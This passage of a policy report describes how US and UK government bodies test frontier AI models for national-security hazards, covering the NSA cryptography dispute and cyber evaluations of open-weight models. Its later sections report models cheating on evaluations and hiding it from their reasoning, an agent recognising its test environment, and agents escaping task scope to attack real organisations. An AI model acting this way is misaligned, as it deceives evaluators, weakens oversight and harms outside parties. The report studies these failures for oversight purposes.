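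Developers may train a model on a widely available test, deliberately or not, and the model's score is then a poor guide to what it can do with new problems. Scale keeps the DualChem data out of circulation for this reason, as Max Fenkell, the company's head of policy, told FedScoop. Secrecy makes the test more trustworthy for the government but harder for outside researchers to check. In March 2026 the US body started work with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Methods like these could help when an evaluator won't reveal the questions and a developer won't hand over the model.

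The arrangement took 20 months from signature to published test. That is quick for building a careful set of questions, but far longer than the few weeks a company spends testing a model before release. Fenkell said Scale could build more such tests in any domain the government cares about. Scale has a commercial interest in doing so, and a sensible government would choose the domains based on its threat models rather than on what a contractor finds easy to turn into questions.

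### The NIST consortium

Much larger groups can help with methods, though not with confidential information. The AI Safety Institute Consortium, which NIST announced in November 2023, brought together more than 280 organisations. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, widened its aims to include AI innovation and adoption, and invited new members. NIST's list of members includes Anthropic, Amazon, Apple and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, as well as Boeing, the Bank Policy Institute and the seed company Beck's Superior Hybrids.

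Six groups do the work. Three are close to the subject of this report:

- The evaluation and measurement group looks for gaps and open questions in the science of testing AI.
- The chemical and biological security group, which NIST is restarting, shares approaches to measurement in those fields.
- The group on annotation for AI risks helps build a tool kit for assessing risks and impacts, for a NIST testing programme called ARIA.

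Another group writes "zero drafts", which are early versions of standards that NIST then submits to private standards bodies. The remaining two groups deal with templates for documenting AI systems and with weaknesses of language models in intelligence analysis, such as leaking sensitive information.

NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* explains that, to join, each organisation must pass a screening and sign a research agreement naming every person who contributes, even informally. Foreign organisations can join, but individuals can't join on their own. NIST expected the work to resume "in earnest" in August 2026, nearly three years after it first announced the consortium.

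Members are allowed to say almost nothing publicly about the consortium beyond a fixed statement in the agreement. They can repost NIST's announcements, and NIST asks to see the draft of any op-ed before publication. The rule probably exists to stop companies from advertising their membership as a government endorsement, since the statement includes a disclaimer that NIST does not evaluate commercial products through the consortium. But the rule also means that outsiders are unlikely to hear about it if a university researcher and a developer disagree in a task group about whether a hazard is worth testing.

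The consortium has many members, some of them competitors, so it is also a poor place to disclose that a new model has helped someone through a difficult step towards making a weapon. It is better suited to agreeing on how to run and describe tests. Companies can then run the tests themselves and share anything sensitive with CAISI under their own agreements.

### Public consultation

Consultation is the most open channel, because people can comment on a NIST draft without a contract, a clearance or a model of their own. NIST has sought comments on two drafts of the misuse guidance described earlier, NIST AI 800-1, and comparing them gives some idea of what comments can change.

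In the second draft, the US AI Safety Institute added appendices on cyber misuse and on chemical and biological misuse. It also expanded the material on evaluation methods, put more weight on marginal risk, and suggested practices for other organisations in the supply chain, such as those that host models. The added detail should help a company investigate a hazard it already has in mind. Involving the supply chain may also expose new hazards, since a hosting company can see forms of misuse that the developer can't.

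In its comments, the Center for Democracy and Technology pointed out that the draft doesn't help prevent bias. Consultation ought to reveal gaps like this, because the people harmed by a hazard may be better at spotting it than the people who build the model. But NIST has published no later draft, so outsiders can't tell whether the comments had any effect.

NIST keeps opening new consultations. It took comments until 31 March 2026 on NIST AI 800-2, a draft on running automated benchmark tests of language models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. Its November draft on measuring uplift is still open for comment. Researchers who ran the biology trials could usefully comment on that draft because they learned how much measured uplift depends on who takes part and whether participants work at a computer or a laboratory bench.

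This channel is limited because the public comments on a document without seeing the model. A commenter can tell NIST that its method overlooks a type of harm, but can't tell it that a particular unreleased model has become good at causing that harm.

### Learning from incidents

Some hazards become known only when something goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during testing, which gave every other developer reason to ask whether its own tests could lead to the same result. A single incident proves that such a failure can happen, though it is weak evidence of how often it will happen again.

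NIST held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026. The programme, NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, lists people from Google, Amazon Web Services, the security company CrowdStrike, Japan's AI Safety Institute and several universities. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, argued at the workshop that people often treat information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as interchangeable, and so design channels that suit none of them. NIST has published the forum's slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), which distinguish the three as follows.

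| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Telling an authority what happened | Containing and repairing the damage |
| When | All the time | After an incident, by a deadline | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Direction | Between all participants | Usually from a company to an authority | Between all participants |
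| Main participants | Developers, researchers and governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The company's own teams and the people affected |

Suppose that while the company is testing its new coding model, the model finds a way out of its simulated network, and an ordinary firewall stops it from reaching anything real. Nobody is harmed, so a rule that covers only harmful incidents would not require a report. There is also little to respond to beyond closing the gap. But the near miss is valuable to other developers, who may be relying on similar simulated networks with no firewall behind them, and they will learn of it only through information sharing.

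If an AI model gets past a firewall and shuts off a real water pump, its developer has to contain the model and help the utility restore the supply. The developer may also have to notify an authority, which can then compare the report with others and warn developers about a pattern that no single company could see. A hazard list improves only if someone compares the reports and shares the findings, but an authority can easily file a report without doing either.

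The Frontier Model Forum runs an information-sharing scheme for its members. The scheme covers three subjects:

- vulnerabilities, such as ways to get past a model's safeguards;
- threats, such as signs that someone is trying to gain access to a model or tamper with it;
- capabilities of concern, such as advanced cyber skills or help with chemical and biological weapons.

Capabilities of concern matter most for finding new hazards, because one developer may see a dangerous ability months before its competitors' models have it.

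The forum warned against information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a duty to report. If telling another company about the firewall near miss counted as a formal notification, the developer's lawyers might well advise its engineers not to share it. The forum also warned against deadlines too short for a thorough analysis. Both points are reasonable, but they suit the companies that support the forum, since voluntary sharing lets a developer choose which embarrassing events to disclose.

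Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University proposed a different remedy at the workshop. Turri had compared records of AI incidents with those in aviation and cybersecurity, and found that the AI records often lack details about the system involved and rely on second-hand accounts. Turri's recommendations include a federal database with mandatory disclosure and a confidential way to submit reports. The two speakers' proposals are compatible. Companies could use a confidential channel for near misses they would hesitate to report formally, and would still have to disclose serious incidents they might prefer to keep quiet.

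Sean McGregor, who directs the AI Incident Database, also noted that it is hard to tell from isolated incidents how likely a repeat is. A team can add a hazard to its list after a single report, but to judge how much attention the hazard deserves, it needs many reports and some idea of how many people use the system.

These channels all depend on someone having recorded what the system did. James Perry, who leads incident response at CrowdStrike, noted in the programme that AI systems often keep no logs. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services advised organisations to decide before an incident which logs they will need, including records of the prompts people send to a model. Without these records, the coding company might know that its model had reached the firewall but not how it got there, and would have little to tell anyone else.

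## What does government expertise add on national-security risks?

With good logs, the coding company could work out how its model reached the firewall, but it wouldn't know whether any foreign government wants to shut off water pumps, or what has stopped those that tried. Governments can offer intelligence about attackers, weapons knowledge that is secret by law, secure places to run classified tests, and the authority to warn the people who defend real systems. Companies mostly lack these.

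### Intelligence about attackers

In the invented pump example, the company knew least about the second stage, in which attackers reach the network that runs the pumps. A security agency could replace the company's guess about that stage with a figure from real intrusions. It might also tell the company that it is worrying about the wrong stage, because the most dangerous groups can already reach such networks but lack someone who understands pumps.

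The encryption that protects internet traffic provides a real case. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and also protects the US government's classified and military networks. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that in December 2026 the NSA warned that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available". These adversaries have copies of the information they want but can't yet read it. An AI company can tell from its own tests that a model is getting better at the relevant mathematics. Its staff may also suspect that someone is storing traffic, since security researchers have worried about this for years, but they can't see who is doing it or what is being kept.

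This information changes when the danger starts. Suppose a hospital sends encrypted records that must stay private for ten years, and a spy stores a copy. Three years later the hospital switches to stronger encryption, and five years after that someone finds a practical way to break the old kind. The spy can then read the stored records two years before they stop being sensitive. A threat model that covered only traffic sent after the attack became practical would leave out everything the hospital sent in the first three years.

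### Knowledge that the law keeps secret

US law restricts information about nuclear weapons design to people with a government clearance, which most employees of an AI company don't have. The company therefore can't write a good test of whether its model reveals nuclear secrets, because nobody there knows the right answers and the people who do can't simply send them to the company.

Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the US nuclear arsenal, to detect conversations about nuclear technology that may be heading towards weapons. The agency gave the company a list of warning signs that people without clearances could use. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones. In August 2025 the company said the classifier had been right 96% of the time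 in preliminary tests. Anthropic could not have compiled a reliable list by itself, and the agency had no way to apply one to the conversations of Anthropic's customers.

The usefulness of such a classifier depends heavily on its false alarm rate, because almost everyone who asks about nuclear physics is harmless. Suppose 100 out of a million conversations about nuclear topics are worrying. A classifier that catches 96 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will produce about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred will be correct. A small test can easily miss this problem, because even with a 1% false alarm rate, a test on 100 harmless conversations has a better than one-in-three chance of producing no false alarms.

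The government contributes in a similar way when it points a company towards a subject without explaining all its reasons, as it did when it chose chemistry for DualChem.

### Classified testing and the TRAINS Taskforce

Some test questions are themselves secret, because asking a model whether a particular shortcut in building a weapon would work reveals that the shortcut is worth asking about. These questions have to stay inside a secure facility, so the model has to be installed there or connected privately. Anthropic has said that the nuclear agency's experts tested its Claude models in a classified environment. Even with its own secure room, the company could not have given its staff clearance to know what those experts know.

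NIST (2026) wrote its May agreements with developers to allow this kind of testing and to adapt to new models. Developers still take a risk, because they have to trust the government with access to their most valuable product.

CAISI has few weapons experts of its own, so it borrows them through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. NIST announced the taskforce on 20 November 2024 in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. It covers subjects including radiological and nuclear security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

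NIST did not assign subjects to particular member agencies, so the right-hand column below shows what each member's ordinary work suggests it can contribute.

| Founding member | What it is well placed to contribute |
|---|---|
| Department of Commerce, through the body now called CAISSI | Agreements with developers, and methods for testing models |
| Department of Defense, including its digital and AI office and the NSA | Military capabilities, code-breaking and foreign cyber threats |
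| Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories | Nuclear and radiological weapons, and scientific computing |
| Department of Homeland Security, including CISA | Attacks on civilian networks and critical infrastructure |
| National Institutes of Health | Biology and medicine |

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State, one of the ten laboratories, announced its membership in 2024 (PNNL, 2024). By May 2026, participants came from more than ten agencies, though NIST did not name the new ones.

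A March presentation by NIST (2026) outlines how the arrangement works. A developer waives its terms of service so that testers can try to break the model's safeguards. Members of the taskforce can help design the tests, take part in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model do something harmful) and assess the risks together. The US body shares the results confidentially with the developer and passes findings to national security agencies for use in their own work.

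A central body greatly reduces the negotiation needed between companies and agencies. If each of five companies dealt separately with each of ten agencies, they would need fifty agreements. With a central body, each company needs one, and the agencies coordinate among themselves. The central body can also turn a classified concern into an instruction that a company is allowed to hear, such as "test this ability again with more time and better tools".

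A company may never learn the reason for the government's advice. That is tolerable when the advice is to run another test, which takes a few days, but harder to accept when it is to delay a release.

### How the UK does it

Before the government renamed it in February 2025, UK AISI said that state-backed evaluators are uniquely able to build national security information into their tests. Partly for this reason, it concentrated on areas where the government had expertise and where it would not repeat other people's work. Its partner on cyber security, the National Cyber Security Centre, is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. When the government renamed the institute, it said the institute would also assess the risks of frontier AI with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation.

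On 12 October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* described a newer task for the two bodies, which is to work out how the country should respond to a serious incident involving AI agents. Such an incident could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually plan for. A developer can shut down its own agent, but it can't plan how hospitals, power companies and the police would work together if the agent had already got into their systems. It also has no right to inspect those systems beforehand.

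The government can also apply what it learns to its own networks. Two pilots with frontier models helped it find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems. An AI company could supply the model, but only the government could allow the search and order the repairs.

### Authority to warn

When a company publishes a blog post about a new danger it has discovered, people may take it for marketing, and nobody has to act on it. In June 2026, intelligence agencies from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems might be close. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they said, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. They urged boards and executives to make sure their defences would work during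 a real incident. The agencies named no AI company and had no model to sell, which probably made the warning easier to believe.

Some warnings also come close to orders. On 2 December 2026, the NSA urged the owners and operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to encryption that can resist quantum computers. It told them which older methods to find and remove, and which could serve as a stopgap on equipment they couldn't yet upgrade. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that eight technology companies, including Google and Cloudflare, endorsed the guidance the same day. No AI company could have set priorities for military networks, and most would not know what equipment is on them.

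### The cryptography case

The NSA issued that warning because AI companies had found a weakness in encryption in 2026. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that take far too long to solve without the key, and a weakness is a shortcut to the solution. Some shortcuts matter only to mathematicians, because a message that takes a million years to read instead of a billion is still safe. Others let an attacker read the message. The public still doesn't know which kind the companies found.

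Anthropic had already published some results. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on two cryptographic methods, but neither attack affected any system in use. On 30 November, the company published papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of some of the new quantum-resistant standards. It had first shown the papers to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers. The attack in the papers would need a quantum computer far more powerful than any that exists.

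The unpublished results worried the government more. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the US testing body that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei traced the private talks back to the summer.

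The companies were good at finding this hazard, because testing an unreleased model's cryptographic skill is ordinary capability evaluation. But they were poorly placed to judge its possible consequences, because that required knowing which sensitive systems still used the weak methods, how long it would take to replace them, and whether another country had found the same shortcut. The NSA could answer at least some of those questions.

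On 3 December, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. The NSA also asked them to leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei reported that one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the research and use it to break encryption.

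VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had then paused such work. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Reuters report that all three had. Reuters's sources said that Anthropic had held back such work since October and that Google's had nearly stopped in November, according to *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found weaknesses "in the underlying mathematics" of some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government. They said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's quantum-resistant standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies had consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when, restricted access to the findings, and tightened security around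 their most capable models. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The companies neither announced nor denied a pause. They argued that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They seem to take the problem seriously, since both are moving the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. An executive order from June 2026 gives government agencies until 2035 to replace theirs, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems.

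By then the NSA was already considering tighter control, according to Reuters' sources in a story carried by Geo News (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). The proposals included requiring security clearances for people in the industry who do sensitive code-breaking work, giving the NSA a first look at significant findings, and limiting how far commercial users could search for weaknesses with AI. On 8 December, the NSA pushed back on reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026), but it did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026). Several news organisations have reported the request, but their reports rely on unnamed sources.

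Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argued against slowing the research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She supports delaying the disclosure of a discovery when defenders need time to repair their systems, but opposes delaying the discovery itself. In her view, delaying discovery gives up the open scrutiny that makes cryptography trustworthy and does not stop adversaries from finding the same mathematics. Goldwasser disclosed in the article that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Others without that interest hold a similar view. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reported that independent experts as well as large companies thought controls on research would hurt national security.

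There is still a reasonable case for a short pause. It can limit how much more there is to steal while defenders replace the weak methods, though it can't undo a discovery. A pause makes most sense if thieves are the main worry, other countries are well behind, and defenders use the time. If another country is only a few months behind, a pause mostly delays American defenders in learning about the next weakness. The companies and the NSA may disagree about how far behind other countries are. The NSA probably has better information, but it can't easily show its evidence, so outsiders have no good way to decide who is right.

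### What secrecy costs

The cryptography case shows how hard it is for outsiders to check a judgment when both the evidence and the criteria are secret. On 2 December, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. In a separate statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) noted that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Both could be true if the main danger is to information that must stay secret for many years, but a bank deciding how much to spend on new encryption this winter would find it hard to check whether that is the explanation.

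Nobody in the government or at the two companies named the affected methods, so people guessed. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from becoming vulnerable. Soghoian, a security researcher, warns that panic could push organisations into rushed upgrades that break important systems.

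The usual argument for secrecy is that naming a weak method would tell attackers where to look years before everyone had replaced it. That is a good reason to withhold the details, but a weaker reason to exclude all independent reviewers. Outside cryptographers examined Anthropic's lattice papers and judged them interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. A similar group could study the secret findings and publish only its conclusion about how urgent the problem is. Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, with NIST speaking for the government. As Soghoian understands it, the experts who currently know the details have promised to keep quiet and risk losing access if they speak.

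Secrecy also makes it harder for other developers to identify hazards. VandeHei reported that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays their release. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime". If a company delays a model because of a classified finding, its competitors may not know to test their own models for the same ability. The taskforce could pass on a general warning, but only to companies that have agreements with the US body.

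Another objection is that security agencies look for enemies and may overlook other kinds of harm. Experts on hostile governments have no particular reason to notice that a model gives bad medical advice or discriminates against job applicants. The subjects NIST named for the taskforce are mostly weapons, attacks and possible targets. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan also tells NIST to remove references to misinformation from its general framework for managing AI risks.

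The objection is weaker for loss of control than it used to be. The NSA helped write NIST's 2026 guidance on control incidents, and the British government is considering how to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human oversight. Cybersecurity agencies are quite well suited to this problem, because an agent that breaks into a network leaves many of the same traces as a human intruder. They may be slower to notice accidents in physical equipment. In SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo worries that someone could manipulate an AI agent running a physical network into switching off its protections. The taskforce lists critical infrastructure among its subjects, so it could test for this.

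Government bodies cover social harms less well. UK AISI still studies some of them, but as a research body with its own priorities, and its partners in cybersecurity and defence were not set up to study them. A developer that treats a security agency's list as complete will miss much of what it should consider under the European Code of Practice.

The most awkward objection is that the NSA, which reads foreign communications, can benefit from the same weaknesses it is supposed to help fix. The US government has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for spying, but Soghoian thinks it is biased toward keeping flaws secret. People have reason to distrust the agency. In 2014, NIST withdrew its recommendation of a method for generating random numbers after documents that Edward Snowden leaked had strengthened suspicions that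 the NSA planted a weakness in it. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses that the AI companies reported, a question only people with access to classified information can answer.

In practice, the government has few alternatives to the NSA, which VandeHei describes as the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models and handle an encryption crisis. The NSA's December advice that everyone replace the affected encryption is also some evidence of good faith, because following it would eventually end any access the agency had gained by exploiting these weaknesses. This evidence is limited because the guidance was mainly for American systems, and foreign targets may be slow to follow it.

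The conflict would get worse if the NSA saw findings before anyone whose only job is defence. The companies told both the NSA and the civilian testing body about their progress, and a rule could require them to do the same with every significant finding. NIST's cryptographers would then learn of a weakness on the same day as the NSA's code-breakers, and could start judging that day which standards need replacing.

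## What have government tests found?

Governments keep most of their ordinary test results private as well. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but only about five reports on them were public. Two covered joint tests with the UK in late 2024, one of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1. The AI Security Institute lists both reports among its publications. The other three covered Chinese models: several from DeepSeek in 2025, then Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, then DeepSeek V4 Pro. One report can cover several models, so the five reports may account for more than five evaluations, but most of the evaluations clearly remain unpublished.

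NIST has since listed three more evaluations, all of Chinese models. The latest is of GLM-5.3, which the company Z.ai released in August 2026. CAISI's testing agreements are with American developers, so the public learns more about models from companies without an agreement than about the models the government sees before release.

UK AISI publishes more about American models and claims a larger effect on them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites the annual report of UK AISI's parent department, which claims that the institute found dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release. Totals like these show how busy the testers were, but a day of automated questions and a month of expert work count the same. When CAISI signed its new agreements in May, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was still unclear what testing standards the agency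 would use.

### Fixes at OpenAI and Anthropic

Government testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI fixed both within one business day, according to Whittaker in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. The testers also found more than a dozen weaknesses in the company's safeguards.

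OpenAI published its own account, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI*, on 12 September 2025. Anthropic published a similar one, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the same day. Anthropic says its work with the two bodies began as consultations and grew into continuing tests, with access to its models at various stages of development. NIST says that both companies made "concrete security improvements" as a result of CAISI's work.

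OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws quickly, which is some evidence that it hadn't known about them, because a company has little reason to leave open a hole it can close in a day. The quick fix is weaker evidence about what would have happened without the test, since OpenAI's staff or an outside researcher might have found the same flaws a week later. The safeguard weaknesses are harder to judge, because a company building a safeguard usually keeps its own list of ways past it, and the government's list may overlap with that one. Everyone who has given this account also benefits from it, since the companies look responsible and the public bodies can show that their funding produces results.

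Dated records would settle most of these doubts. Before a test starts, the company could give an auditor a sealed copy of its risk register, including the fixes it has already scheduled. The testers would date each finding. The auditor would compare the two lists and publish only the counts. If a weakness appears in the testers' findings but not in the register, the government probably found it first. If it appears in both but the company had scheduled no fix, the test may still have changed the company's priorities.

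The overlap would also give a rough idea of how many weaknesses both sides missed. Suppose the company's list has 20 weaknesses and the government testers find 12, of which 9 are new and 3 are already on the company's list (all invented figures). The testers caught 3 of the company's 20, or 15%. If they caught 15% of all the weaknesses that exist, the total is about 80, and the two lists together contain only 29. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. The true total is probably higher than 80, because both teams tend to find the easy weaknesses, which makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance.

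To show that a government identified a new hazard, we would also need to know that the company's threat models didn't already cover it. Finding a new way past an existing safeguard is useful, but the company had presumably identified the hazard before it built the safeguard.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI can test an open-weight model without the developer's help, because anyone can download and run the model's parameters. For *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, CAISI (2026) ran the model on cloud hardware in April and tested it on nine benchmarks in five areas: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The table shows six of the nine benchmarks, with two American models for comparison.

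| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Security challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

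DeepSeek's model scores close to Opus 4.6 in the first two rows and well below it in the last three. PortBench and the puzzle set are not public, so developers have had little chance to train on them.

CAISI combined the scores using a method from school examinations, treating each model as a student and each task as a question. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. On this scale, every additional 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

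CAISI's combined score put V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose had put it level with models that were about two months old. Either side could have chosen tests that suited it, though CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. Its decision to count the five areas equally is a matter of judgment, and someone who cares mainly about science or mathematics would see a much smaller gap.

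This evaluation does little to identify hazards. Only one of the nine benchmarks measures an obviously dangerous skill, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on it from a subset of the tasks. The report includes neither a threat model nor a measure of uplift. The evaluation is most useful to the US government as a measure of how far ahead American companies are. DeepSeek also couldn't reliably fix any hazard the evaluation found, because it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

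### Four to seven months behind

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) covered only cyber skills. Testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to eight that usually need ten years' experience in the field. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

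The testers also used "The Last Ones", a longer exercise that simulates an attack on a company network. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, a closed model nearly seven months older, which gives the upper end of the estimate. AISI trusts this figure less than the first because it used fewer exercises of this kind. In AISI's unpublished tests of models from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

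The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and ban accounts, but the developer of an open-weight model can do little once people have their own copies. By this estimate, defenders therefore have roughly four to seven months to prepare before attackers can get similar abilities from open models that no one monitors. They may have less time, since the testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models.

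Cheaper models also let attackers try more often. At advertised prices, a full-length run of the network exercise cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so about 70 runs with V4 Pro cost as much as one with Opus 4.5. V4 Pro made less progress per attempt, but some attacks need to succeed only once.

UK AISI estimated that V4 Pro was five months behind on its short tasks, while CAISI estimated that the same model was eight months behind overall. These estimates can both be right, because the gap in months depends on what is tested.

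Frontier models also improve more in a month than they used to. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, UK AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks frontier models can do reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, models four to seven months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. Progress has since been faster than that trend, so the gap in ability between models may not shrink even if the lag in months does.

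AISI warned that it couldn't use its estimate to predict when open models would match the large improvements that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had shown in April. Some evidence about the timing soon came from another Chinese model.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, CAISI (2026) and UK AISI reported their results on 23 July, which left four days to act on them before the weights were due. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the two bodies could run.

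In one test, models had to write attack code for 41 known flaws in V8, part of the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved full control of its target, while the leading models did so for an average of 20 flaws. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards for this comparison. Kimi K3's safeguards were on but didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

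Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable models completed it six and seven times. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, so the result shows that Kimi K3 can complete the attack but gives only a rough idea of how often it would. The simulated network had no defenders, and the testers gave the model its initial access. CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access and told it to attack.

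TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released the weights. The joint test gave defenders useful warning, but no public evidence shows that it changed the model or delayed the release.

### Is the model really doing the test?

A test score is valid only if the model solved the task in the intended way. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model checked had tried to cheat on cyber tests at least some of the time. The checks covered five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its attempts, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

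Cheating here means taking a shortcut that is against the rules or outside the task, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the computer that runs the test. A model that looks up the answer can get the same score as one that has the skill, so undetected cheating makes models look more dangerous than they are.

Evaluators can't reliably detect cheating by asking the models about it or reading their written reasoning. When asked, the models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. AISI staff check transcripts by hand, and AISI says that to the best of its knowledge no cheating has inflated its published results. This assurance is reasonable, but it can't cover cheating that the staff missed.

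A model that realises it is being tested can cause the opposite error by behaving better than usual or hiding an ability. Concealing a test from a model is hard. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute placed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in an isolated environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute and one of its human operators. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence than a successful attack, which shows that the model has the ability, because a model that doesn't carry out an attack may lack the ability or may have recognised the test. The OpenClaw result doesn't show that models behaved differently in the tests above.

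### The July 2026 incident

UK AISI also described a near miss in its 21 July post on cheating. A setup error had made a task impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's own test systems. The attempt did no damage, and the institute strengthened those systems. On 25 July, four days after the post, agents in another of the institute's cyber tests began acting against people outside it.

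AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes the test, which compared two simulated networks using seven models and 122 runs. The testers had given the agents internet access, because a real attacker would have it, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond their task and targeted real people and organisations.

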